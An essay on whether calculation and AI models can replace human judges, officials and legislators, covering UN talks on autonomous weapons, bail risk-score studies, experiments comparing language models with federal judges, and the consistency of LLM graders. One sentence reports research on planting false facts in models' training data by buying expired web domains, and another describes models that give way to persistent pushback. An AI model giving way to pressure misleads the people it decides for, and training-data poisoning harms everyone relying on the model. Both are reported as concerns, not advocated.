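Some lawyers ask whether an enactment made entirely by a machine would be law at all. In *AI and The Ordinance of Reason*, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren reply to Jeremy Christiansen, a law professor who had imagined a "Congress.ai" that issues laws without consulting any human. Their title alludes to Thomas Aquinas's definition of law as an ordinance of reason for the common good, made and published by whoever has care of the community. A machine might be able to supply the reasons and publish the law. But "care of the community" can mean either holding an office or being concerned for the community's good, and people could assign only the office to a machine.

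Supporters of delegation point out that legislatures already let unelected bodies decide. When a central bank raises interest rates, some families lose their homes, and voters cannot dismiss the bankers for it. Constitutional courts strike down laws that a majority wanted. Juries in many countries give no reasons for their verdicts. If those arrangements are legitimate, it is hard to insist that every public decision must be made by someone who explains it and can be voted out.

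Parliament could give a machine a mandate and later change it, as it can with central banks and courts, at least by amending the constitution. One difference would remain, which is that people staff these bodies and live under their own decisions. That matters a great deal for juries, whose members are supposed to be the defendant's equals, but very little for central banks, because an interest rate is no more legitimate when the governor also has to live with it. The comparison with these bodies therefore supports letting a machine set interest rates within a mandate, if it did so well, but gives less support to replacing a jury with one.

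Human decisions also harm claimants. The imaginary system is as good as the best official, but other officials decide most claims. Suppose the office decides 10,000 claims a year, its officials get 8% of them wrong, and its best official, like the machine, gets 3% wrong. Keeping people in charge then means 500 more wrong decisions a year. Anyone who insists on human decisions for the sake of claimants' dignity has to explain what those 500 claimants gain from them.

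Letting each claimant choose between a person and a machine would remove some of the difficulty, but it would not help where other people bear the risk. A defendant could choose either the judge or the machine, depending on which was more likely to release him, and a construction firm would choose the official if its owner had gone to school with him.

### Decisions to kill

The most determined campaign to keep decisions with people concerns autonomous weapons. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) reports that on 4 September 2026 a group of government experts at the United Nations in Geneva agreed to describe these as weapons that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The post warns that this wording may cover any part of a network that could contribute to an attack, so it might include a targeting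 system such as the Pentagon's Maven if its output fed a weapon able to fire by itself.

The experts in the talks on autonomous weapons agreed to require control and human judgment to ensure that attacks comply with international law, according to their chair in a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) calls the final report "significantly watered down". The requirement survived, but if its only purpose is to keep attacks lawful, it becomes harder to defend once a weapon obeys the law more reliably than soldiers do. Russia already makes a similar argument. Its delegate said that such weapons have big advantages for complying with humanitarian law and that he saw no convincing case for new restrictions, though he accepted human control in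 a form that each state would choose. Turkey said for the record, in another United Nations transcript, that the words "human judgment" create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control.

On 21 November the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave the experts two more years to develop an international instrument. They left open whether it will be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate". A month earlier, 163 states had called for negotiations in a committee of the General Assembly. But the convention works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement, and the United States and Russia opposed binding rules.

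Only some of the campaigners' arguments against autonomous weapons would hold however good the machine. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) lists indiscriminate attacks and algorithmic bias alongside the erosion of accountability. The International Committee of the Red Cross says that autonomous weapons can be unpredictable, and also that states must never hand "life-and-death decisions" to machines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). If a weapon could tell soldiers from civilians better than the best soldier, it would answer the worries about bias, unpredictability and indiscriminate attack. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that robots might behave better in war than people, because they would not shoot out of fear or revenge. If he is right, some civilians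 would die because a person, rather than a robot, had to decide when to fire.

A ban on handing over such decisions would apply even to Arkin's robot. So would the ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly that ICRC (2026) recommended in a working paper for the experts' last session. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator on unlawful killings, argued for such limits in 2013 on the grounds that machines, which have neither morality nor mortality, should not have the power of life and death over people, and that someone should deliberate before a person is killed. But an artillery crew firing over twenty kilometres never sees the people it kills and cannot deliberate about any of them. Heyns's argument therefore implies either that much of ordinary warfare is wrong or that a person need only decide on each attack and may leave the choice of individual targets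 to the weapon.

People can also remain accountable when they delegate a decision to a machine. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* quotes an earlier chair's summary, which records that the law of war binds states and individuals, not machines. A court could hold a commander responsible for sending an autonomous weapon into a town, just as it could if she had ordered a bombardment, provided she knew roughly what the weapon would do.

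Another argument is that people can refuse orders, and it gets stronger as autonomous weapons improve. In August 1991, officers of an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev failed. Rulers who want to use force against their own people have always needed soldiers willing to do it. With enough autonomous weapons, they would need only the few people who control the weapons. Engineers could build weapons that refuse unlawful orders, but whoever controls the software could remove that restriction. Automating a benefits office would remove a similar check, because some clerks told to cut off the government's opponents would refuse or tell a journalist. The possibility of refusal is a reason to keep many people involved in coercive decisions, even if machines would make each one well.

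### What citizens say they want

In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 Americans, around six in ten said AI should play no role in decisions about how to govern the country, though about seven in ten accepted at least a small role for it in searching for benefit fraud. Europeans appeared more receptive in a 2021 survey by IE University in Madrid, in which 51% favoured giving some seats in their national parliament to an algorithm, with large differences between countries. But the question covered only a limited number of seats, and some respondents may have been expressing an opinion of their politicians. In an experiment published in 2020, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 people to assess different ways of making European Union policy. Participants rated decisions by an algorithm alone as the least legitimate, but they rated politicians working with an algorithm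 about as highly as politicians alone on the quality of the process and its results.

None of these surveys shows whether people object to machines as such or expect them to decide badly. Small-group discussions give some indication. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues, 2020) reports on workshops held in late 2019 with 60 people in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States, about uses such as credit scoring and law enforcement. The participants thought AI applied rigid criteria well but was largely incapable of morally complex judgment. They valued being able to negotiate with a decision-maker who could look beyond the formal criteria. These views are mostly about what machines can do, and people who have since tried to negotiate with a chatbot may hold different ones.

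A pollster could separate the two objections by asking people whether they would still want a person to decide if the machine decided as well as the best official. Their answers would not settle whether they are owed a human decision-maker. But if authority depends on consent, a government that wants to hand a decision to a machine needs its citizens to agree, even if an engineer would consider their reason for refusing out of date.

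## Whether calculation decides better than judges and officials

The excellent machine in those arguments is hypothetical. Researchers can test whether real systems decide better than the people those systems would replace, and they began doing so long before governments could buy AI.

### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of forecasting how someone will fare. A clinician can read the person's file, perhaps interview them, and form an opinion, or a statistician can put a few facts about them into a formula whose weights come from past cases. Meehl found about twenty studies that had tried both, on questions such as who would finish a training course, recover from psychosis or reoffend. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better.

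In 2000 William Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison between formulas and experts, using 136 studies from psychology and medicine. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Experts were clearly more accurate in only eight studies. In about half of the rest the formula was clearly more accurate, and in the other half the two performed about equally well. Experts' experience made no difference, and they did relatively worse when they had information from interviews. Because the two so often performed equally well, the formulas' advantage is smaller than people who cite this work often suggest, but a formula that only matches an expert is still preferable if it costs less than the expert's time.

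Formulas succeed partly because they are consistent. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg built formulas that imitated individual clinicians, by working out how much weight each clinician seemed to give to different test results. Most of these formulas diagnosed patients more accurately than the clinicians they imitated, presumably because a formula always gives the same result the same weight, while a tired clinician may not.

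Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule a formula. The formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but his doctor knows he has just broken his leg. Aristotle's judge similarly departs from the law in a case the legislator did not foresee. The danger is that people who are free to overrule a formula see such exceptions too often. A good test of officials' judgment is therefore how often they are right when they overrule one.

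Experts on politics have done no better than clinicians. The political scientist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from 284 political experts over about twenty years, and simple rules, such as assuming that a trend would continue, did at least as well as most of them. But Tetlock's experts were only forecasting, and someone who correctly predicts that a government will fall still has to decide whether to lend it money.

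### Outcomes that nobody sees

Bail decisions are harder to score than forecasts, because nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Researchers can't assume he would have behaved like released defendants with the same record, because the judge may have jailed him for something the record leaves out, such as a threat he made in court.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, found a way round part of this problem with data from New York City, where courts assigned cases more or less at random to judges who differed in leniency. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss their court date. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 miss theirs. The algorithm starts with the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all known because they were released,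 and jails the ten it rates as riskiest. If six of those ten had missed court, the remaining 80 include 12 who did, compared with 15 among the 80 the strict judge released.

This method can estimate what would happen if a lenient judge were stricter, but not what would happen if the algorithm released people whom even the most lenient judge jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues tried a range of assumptions for those people. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports simulations in which the algorithm decided every case. Crime, which here mostly means missing court, fell by up to 24.7% if the algorithm jailed as many people as the judges had, or the number in jail could fall by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

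The judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk defendants accused of something minor and jail low-risk defendants accused of something serious. Stricter judges jailed extra people at every level of risk, not just the next riskiest defendants. As with Goldberg's clinicians, a model that imitated the judges did better than the judges did.

The economist Ashesh Rambachan later reanalysed these data with weaker assumptions about what the judges wanted. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, he estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Letting an algorithm decide the cases in which judges made such mistakes was clearly better than leaving every case to the judges. Letting it decide every case could be better or worse, depending on how one weighs crime against jailing people. This supports more limited automation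 than the 24.7% and 41.9% figures suggest.

### Judges who overrule a score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who saw a risk score before deciding and could overrule the recommendation based on it. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overruled the recommendation in 18% of all cases, and in more than half of the cases where the recommendation was to detain.

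A judge may overrule a score only because she wants to release more people than its designers did, which is a difference in values, not a mistake. To exclude such differences, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they estimated how many of the 85% with the lowest scores would have missed court or been arrested again if released. Judges had jailed some of these people, so the estimate relied on what happened to defendants whose judges released nearly everyone with such scores.

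About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides raised the share of released defendants who got into trouble by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release, though the margin of error is nearly 28 points either way. Of the people the judges released, 15.9% got into trouble, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released. The difference could be due to chance, but if the judges had been good at identifying risky defendants, the people they released should have done clearly better than defendants as a whole.

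The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. To find out what good judges did differently, Angelova and colleagues took a broader group, every judge whose chance of being worse than the algorithm was below 90%, and compared them with the rest. Some of this group probably don't beat the algorithm, so the comparison is only suggestive. The better judges overruled the score about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on record, but they differed in how they used facts the algorithm didn't have. In a survey about setting money bail, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race.

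The weaker judges also jailed people for having an address in another state, which predicts little, and paid too little attention to warnings from pretrial officers, such as that a defendant was a danger to a witness. After a released defendant in another case was arrested for serious violence, these judges became harsher towards unrelated low-risk defendants. Experience on the bench did not predict who judged well, but former police officers were less likely to be in the better group. Judges who did badly in the first half of the period tended to do badly in the second, so luck does not explain the differences.

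Some judges, then, do notice decisive facts that the score leaves out, but most of those who think they have noticed one are wrong. A court would struggle to let only the good judges overrule the score, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify most of the good ones.

The study probably did not capture judgment at its best. The judges usually decided before the hearing, from a short written report. The hearing itself rarely lasted five minutes and almost never included a prosecutor. By Smith's standard, many of the judges were probably reckoning too, and less accurately than the machine. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an experiment in which a rule with two factors best predicted the bail decisions of about three-quarters of participants, although judges say they consider many more.

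Some officials outside the courts seem to use risk scores more carefully. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied workers who screen calls to a child maltreatment hotline. The workers were less likely to follow the tool when a technical fault had made its score wrong, so they can't have been relying on the score alone.

### Two randomised trials

Researchers need fewer assumptions if they can randomize which cases come with a score. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues did this for 1,891 arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2024). A judge there either releases a defendant on a signature or demands cash bail. In a random half of the cases, the judge saw the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal record.

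Randomisation gets round the unseen outcomes with a little algebra. A decision is wrong if the judge releases someone who then offends, or demands bail from someone who would have behaved well if released. Let *a* be the share of all defendants whom the judge releases and who offend, *b* the share whom the judge releases and who behave well, and *q* the share who would behave well if released. The share of wrong decisions is then *a* + (*q* − *b*). Nobody knows *q*, but chance makes it about the same in both halves, so it cancels out when one half is subtracted from the other. The score changes the share of wrong decisions by

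(*a*₁ − *a*₀) − (*b*₁ − *b*₀),

where 1 marks the cases with the score and 0 those without. The court's records contain all four numbers.

In interim results, seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it about 5.6 percentage points more often, but it did not detectably change the share of wrong decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that the score alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly by requiring bail from more people who would have behaved well. A language model also did worse than the judge, but the paper dates from 2024 and current models are much stronger.

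These results seem to contradict those from New York and the mid-Atlantic city, probably because the studies compared different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only how well the algorithm ranked people by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the score together with the county's cut-offs, which were harsher than the judge's decisions. The sophistication of the software does not explain the difference, because the mid-Atlantic score was also a simple points system.

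Their measure of wrong decisions also counts a needless demand for bail as equally bad as a missed offender. This implies that bail is justified only when the probability of a new crime is above 0.5. Only about a quarter of the Wisconsin defendants were accused of a new crime, so a system that demands bail more often than the judge will usually look worse by this measure, even if it ranks defendants well by risk.

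In Utah, the same score's recommendations were more lenient than the judges' decisions. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a randomised trial of 9,855 cases there. The share of all cases in which the score's recommendation was release but the judge demanded cash bail was 52.7% when judges did not see the score and 46.1% when they did.

Imai and colleagues find that whether judges decided better with or without the score depends on how much harm one thinks bail does, how bad one thinks a new crime is, and how much one regrets demanding bail from someone who would have behaved well without it. The more harmful one considers bail, the stronger the case for showing judges the score. Under some other weightings, judges did better without the score, or the data did not show which group did better.

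They also show why an accurate risk score can be a poor guide. Suppose two defendants each have a 30% chance of rearrest if released without bail. Cash bail would cut the risk to 5% for the first but leave it at 30% for the second. If a rearrest does 1 unit of harm and bail does *c* units, releasing either defendant without bail has an expected harm of 0.30. Demanding bail has an expected harm of *c* + 0.05 for the first and *c* + 0.30 for the second. Bail is worthwhile for the first defendant if *c* is below 0.25, but never for the second, although their risk scores are the same. Imai and colleagues propose a "triage score" that would account for this difference, but they have not yet built one.

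Existing risk scores are not very accurate. In a systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, a defendant who got into trouble had a higher pretrial score than one who did not 64% to 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that comparisons between algorithms and judges give mixed results, and that giving judges scores has so far had modest effects at most.

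### The same case before different people

Several studies have measured how much a decision depends on who makes it. In 2007 Jaya Ramji-Nogales and colleagues reported that a Colombian asylum seeker in Miami had an 88% chance of success before one immigration judge and a 5% chance before another in the same court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that such extreme differences appear even when courts assign asylum cases at random. In the city Angelova and colleagues studied, the strictest judges released just over 70% of defendants and the most lenient more than 95%. Mullainathan, one of the economists who conducted the New York study, says that the same judge also treats cases differently from day to day.

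A formula would remove these differences, but the differences don't show which decisions were right. The two Miami judges can't both have been applying the law well. A formula that granted about half of the claims might still refuse people in danger and admit people who were safe. Its designers couldn't easily check for these errors, because no one can observe what would have happened to people granted asylum if they had gone home, and governments seldom track what happens to those they deport. If the designers trained the formula on past decisions, they would have to choose which judge it should imitate.

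Differences between officials can help researchers estimate what would have happened if a case had been decided the other way. Nicole Maestas and colleagues found in 2013 that for about 23% of American applicants for disability benefits, the result depended on which examiner received the file. By comparing strict and lenient examiners, they estimated that the employment rate of these applicants would have been 28 percentage points higher without the benefit. The estimate is an average, so it doesn't show which applicants would have worked, and it doesn't settle who should have received the money.

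### Aims that the record leaves out

The bail studies evaluate judges by the outcomes that courts and police recorded. Records of new arrests miss many crimes and depend partly on where the police patrol. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have more confidence in records of failure to appear, which the court observes directly. But even a perfect record of who returned to court would be a fair standard only for a judge whose sole aim was to predict who would return.

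In New York and the mid-Atlantic city, the law required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial, which is partly why researchers chose to study bail. When sentencing, a judge may also consider how much punishment an offender deserves and what sentence would deter others. Young offenders are more likely to reoffend, but many people think they are less to blame. When Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing, judges departed from its recommendations partly because of offenders' ages. This might have looked like a mistake in a study that measured only reoffending.

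Judges may also want to protect themselves. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain defendants. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants changed little. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that advice to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. The advice seems to have made leniency less risky for the judge, perhaps because a judge who followed it could share the blame if something went wrong. A decision that looks like the result of a bad forecast may therefore come from a good forecast combined with fear of bad publicity. Few people would call that good judgment, but more accurate predictions would not fix it.

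How much weight to give liberty is a separate question. If the mid-Atlantic city's most lenient judge had decided all 37,855 cases, about 9,500 more people would have gone free than under the strictest. Angelova and colleagues can estimate which of these judges chose better among the defendants, given how many each released, but they designed their method to leave open how many a judge should release. Two people can accept every number in the study and still disagree about how many to release if one thinks that jailing an innocent person for a month is a grave wrong and the other mainly fears burglary.

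### The decisions the evidence covers

The evidence for calculation is strongest for frequent, similar decisions about individual cases that depend on a forecast, where the law has settled the aim and someone records the outcome within months. Bail decisions come close where judges may consider only risk, as do choices about which restaurants or tax returns to inspect. In such cases, a government that lets officials overrule a well-tested formula should have evidence that their overrides help. The studies don't cover decisions that turn on what a legal standard means, such as whether a claimant "could reasonably have known" about an overpayment, or choices between policies.

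A trial in a benefits office could extend the evidence to legal standards. The office would assign overpayment cases at random to an official, a system, or an official who sees the system's proposal. Before the office collected any money, experienced adjudicators would interview each claimant and decide the case again without knowing who or what had made the first decision. They would have to do this whether or not the claimant had complained. Several adjudicators should decide each case separately to show how far they agree, because if they often disagreed, their verdicts would be a poor standard for judging the first decisions.

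The size of the trial would depend on how much better the system was. If officials got 8% of cases wrong and the system 3%, researchers would need about 320 cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the system got 7% wrong, they would need about 11,000 in each group. Parliament or a minister would also have to decide beforehand how to weigh wrongful demands against missed debts.

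A panel could not grade a parliament's choice of a carbon tax in this way, because the panelists would disagree for the same reasons as the members of parliament. Researchers could still check whether a model or the ministry's economists predicted more accurately how much each tax rate would cut emissions.

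## Whether language models can exercise judgment

Language models can at least try to work out what a law means, unlike the tools in the bail studies, which forecast what a defendant will do. In a 2024 insurance case, an American appeals judge, Kevin Newsom, asked an AI model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". He called the answer helpful, although the case was decided on other grounds, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. A program made of coded rules could have answered only if its rules already covered trampolines.

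A model can do similar work on the benefits claimant's file. It can identify that the 900 covers three months, point out that the rule is written for monthly pay, and propose reclaiming 150. Kant's regress and Aristotle's unforeseen cases are still good arguments against coded rules, but machines can now attempt work that these arguments once ruled out.

Someone who says that a model exercises judgment may mean that its decisions are as good as a judge's, that it reaches them the way a judge does, or that it has something at stake in getting them right. A model could meet one of these descriptions without meeting the others. Most experiments compare models with judges only on the decisions they make.

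### The war crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave American federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. The researchers wrote briefs that focused on one simple issue of law. They varied whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically or unsympathetically. The portrayal had no bearing on the legal issue.

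The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but the rates at which they upheld the decision differed by 45% between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy but not the defendant's character. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared these 31 judges with 91 students from elite law schools and found that the students followed the precedent and ignored the sympathetic details.

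Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model. Precedent strongly affected its rulings and sympathy did not, so it decided like the students. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), they describe trying to make it decide more like the professionals by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by explicitly telling it to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. They concluded that the model was a formalist, meaning a judge who decides by legal rules alone.

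They also thought GPT-4o was probably the worse judge. In passages that Norton and Rapoport quote, they argue that human judges can depart from a rule when it would produce a bad outcome, and that GPT-4o must be worse than the professionals unless students are better than them too. That inference is weak, because experienced judges may be better than students for reasons unrelated to how strictly they follow rules, such as skill at running a hearing or doubting a witness. The experiment tested neither skill.

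### Rules, standards and GPT-5

In their 2026 follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran repeated an experiment from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022), in which 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide a case about a car accident. The judges had to determine whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. Those assigned to a court in Wyoming applied a rule that selects the law of the state where the accident happened. Those assigned to a court in South Dakota applied a standard that selects the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to be the state where both parties lived. They also varied the place of the accident and which party was more sympathetic, which made eight versions.

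The judges followed the law in 52% of cases and GPT-5 in all of them, according to Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*. The judges followed it somewhat more often under the rule than under the standard, though this could be chance. Sympathy had no detectable effect on the model or, this time, on the judges. The large effect in the war crimes appeal may therefore be weak evidence of how judges behave in ordinary cases.

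GPT-5 was the better judge if the measure is how well a judge follows the law. Posner and Saran leave open whether that is the right measure, because under a standard a judge may choose a different state's law to avoid a result that seems wrong. The model's perfect score for South Dakota shows that it read the standard the way Klerman and Spamann did, and it may have treated the standard as a rule. *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* describes a flaw in the experiment. The rule always favours the place of the accident, and the standard always favours the parties' home. A judge who preferred the law of the accident's location would therefore appear to follow the law in Wyoming but not in South Dakota.

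The scores of other models make it harder to interpret the judges' 52% as a sign of wisdom. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also followed the law in every case, and its predecessor did so in 92% of cases. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout followed it in 50%, the rate expected from chance, and few people would credit them with a mature sense of when to depart from the law. Showing that the judges have this sense would require evidence that they departed from the law in the right cases.

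### Strictness and exceptions

Neither experiment tested for equity in Aristotle's sense, in which a judge departs from the law because the legislator did not foresee the case, not because the defendant seems likeable. A judge who upholds a conviction more readily when the defendant is unpleasant is doing what Weber hoped bureaucracy would prevent. GPT-4o's indifference to the defendant's character was therefore a virtue, at least on that legal issue. But neither experiment included a case in which the rule clearly gave the wrong result, so they do not show whether the models could recognise one.

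A better test would vary a relevant exception and an irrelevant detail separately. Researchers could prepare four versions of the claimant's file. In two, she earned the 900 in March, and in the other two, the 900 is three months' wages. In one of each pair her letter is polite, and in the other it is rude. A good judge would adjust the debt according to when she earned the money and ignore the tone. A judge who ignored both would be too rigid, and one whose decision changed with the tone would be unfair.

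Some judges regard strictness as part of their job. Norton, chief judge of a federal bankruptcy court in Missouri, tells Rapoport that if the law and the evidence compel her to create a bad precedent, she will "hold my nose and do it". She may then add a footnote saying that she dislikes the result, or urge the higher court to reconsider. She is obeying the law, but also exercising a kind of judgment that does not show up in a count of rulings. Spamann and Klöhn's findings are a reason for some caution, since judges' own accounts may leave out what influenced their decisions.

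Judging also involves conducting a hearing, not only deciding a case from a prepared file. In one case from *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (2025), the simulated judge directed the debate to the key issues more clearly than the human judge had. In another case, the human judge had the defendant check his written statement before accepting it as evidence, but the simulated judge failed to apply such basic safeguards.

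### Moral dilemmas and instructions

An office might try to correct a model that is too strict or too lenient with an instruction. Christoph Engel, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Alison Kim tested how well this works on the trolley problem, which asks whether to sacrifice one person to save several, and on similar dilemmas. According to the abstract reproduced in Roth's *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs* (2026), GPT's choices differed markedly from people's. The researchers then told the models which moral principle to apply. An instruction to treat some acts as wrong whatever their results had essentially no effect on GPT-4, which chose the best total outcome. The newer o3-mini followed that instruction but did not balance the two principles when asked to.

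Of four models from other companies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to people's choices, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the most responsive to instructions. Several of these models are small or old, and newer ones probably follow instructions better. The inability to balance is still worrying for government, because statutes often tell officials to weigh one thing against another, such as public money against a family's hardship. When a legislature changes that balance, the model's decisions need to change too.

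People may also want a model to apply their own values rather than the population's. Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, had 15 people train a GPT-4o agent to decide for them whether doctors should attempt resuscitation. Across five scenarios, including terminal cancer and a family that disagreed, participants agreed with the agent 86.7% of the time. They cite research in which relatives and other human proxies misrepresented patients' wishes in about a third of cases. The figures are not directly comparable because these participants were healthy enough to explain their preferences to the agent just before it chose. But the study is evidence against the idea that only someone who shares a person's life can predict what that person would want.

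### The same file twice

Developers often use language models to grade other models' answers, and they have measured how consistent the grades are. Grading differs from deciding legal cases, but similar weaknesses probably occur in both. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that one model's grades agreed 86% of the time across repeated trials, and compares this with 81% agreement among people in an earlier study. This comparison favors the model, because the 81% is agreement between different people rather than between one person's repeated grades. A fairer test would have the same person grade the same answer twice.

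Language models are less consistent when cases are close. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that 21.2% of individual outcomes changed when a comparison of two models was rerun under the same conditions. The two models were similar in quality, so many of the cases had no obvious winner. The cases that an office would send to an experienced official are often close too.

A model's judgment can also depend on how a request is worded. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 models on 880 items and found that rewording a request lowered agreement on all four of its tasks, beyond the variation that repetition alone produced. One benefits claimant might write that she rang the office and they said it was fine, while another, with a lawyer's help, might write that she relied on the express advice of an authorised officer. A good model should try to treat them alike, as a good official would.

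An office can make a model's answers more stable across repeated runs, but *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) finds that they can become less stable across rewordings at the same time, or the reverse. A stable answer can also be wrong. By Condorcet's formula, if a model refuses a particular claim in 60% of runs, the majority of 101 runs will refuse it about 98% of the time. Using the majority answer therefore helps if refusal is correct, but makes the error nearly certain if it is not.

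People's judgments can vary for reasons that have nothing to do with the decision. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study of Louisiana judges, who gave juveniles harsher sentences in the week after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. A language model's answers can depend on details that are just as irrelevant.

*Jagged Judges* (2026) tests whether nine models' verdicts on 14 tasks hold up under pushback. It gives the example of someone who appeals against an automated moderation decision with a counterargument. Appeals would be pointless if the model never changed its verdict, and they would favour people with time to argue if it gave way to anyone persistent. To tell whether a model was persuaded or just gave in, researchers have to compare its responses to good and bad arguments of the same length and tone.

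### One model for everyone

Suppose 10,000 claimants relied on wrong advice from the office's chatbot, and 60% of officials would excuse them. If officials decide the cases separately, about 6,000 claimants keep their money, and which ones depends on which official handled the case. A single model that always gives the same answer would excuse all of them or none. This is fairer in one respect, because it treats like cases alike. But disagreement among officials also shows their superiors and the courts that the question is open, and a model's uniform answers can make it look settled.

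The choice of model can matter more than the facts of a case. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* collected 158,388 answers from five AI systems on whether someone should break a contract for a better deal if they can fully compensate the other party. When the models were not addressing a lawyer, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 3.9% of cases. Lawyers and economists have argued about this question for decades, so an office that picked one of these models for its price would also have taken a side, probably without knowing it.

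*Generative Gap Filling* roughly measures how well one model can stand in for many people. A typical respondent's answers were 21 to 23 points from the crowd's average, compared with 19.7 for GPT-4.1 and 22.9 for Claude Opus 4.1. Each model was therefore about as good a guide to the general view as one typical respondent. It is normal to let one such person decide a single case, but few people would let them decide every case in the country.

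A model that decides for everyone is also a more attractive target. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* reports that a speaker at an event cited research by Google staff, which found that someone could plant a false fact in models' training data by spending as little as $60 on expired web domains.

Replacing the model can change the outcome for everybody at once. Caputo proposes that when a model update in effect amends the rule the model applies, the agency should have to go through a formal process, as it would to change the rule itself. The agency would also have to record each version and how it performed. To know whether an update had in effect amended the rule, the agency would have to run the old and new versions on the same cases, including close ones, since two models that agree on every easy case may still differ on those.

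### Choosing experiments and noticing what matters

Scientific research also requires decisions that no rule settles, and researchers can often check how those decisions turned out. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models choose experiments for eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting data for training a language model. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent did all the programming. Jaffe and Sherburn gave 24 human experts the same problems, agent and 40 hours of processor time, and compared the models with the best human attempt on each problem.

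A model was counted as twice as efficient as the best expert if it reached in 20 hours a score that took the expert 40. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. The model's average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. By Smith's account, a model that chooses a promising experiment is still reckoning, but many scientists would call the same choice judgment if a colleague made it.

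The models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result meant anything. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to check. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, but none of the experts' submissions did either.

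The models could also see how each attempt scored. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and told the models only that a score existed. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts, who had seen the scores, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, this could be chance, but a real fall would not be surprising. A minister who sets a carbon tax does not get a score within ten minutes, and the parties disagree about what the score should measure.

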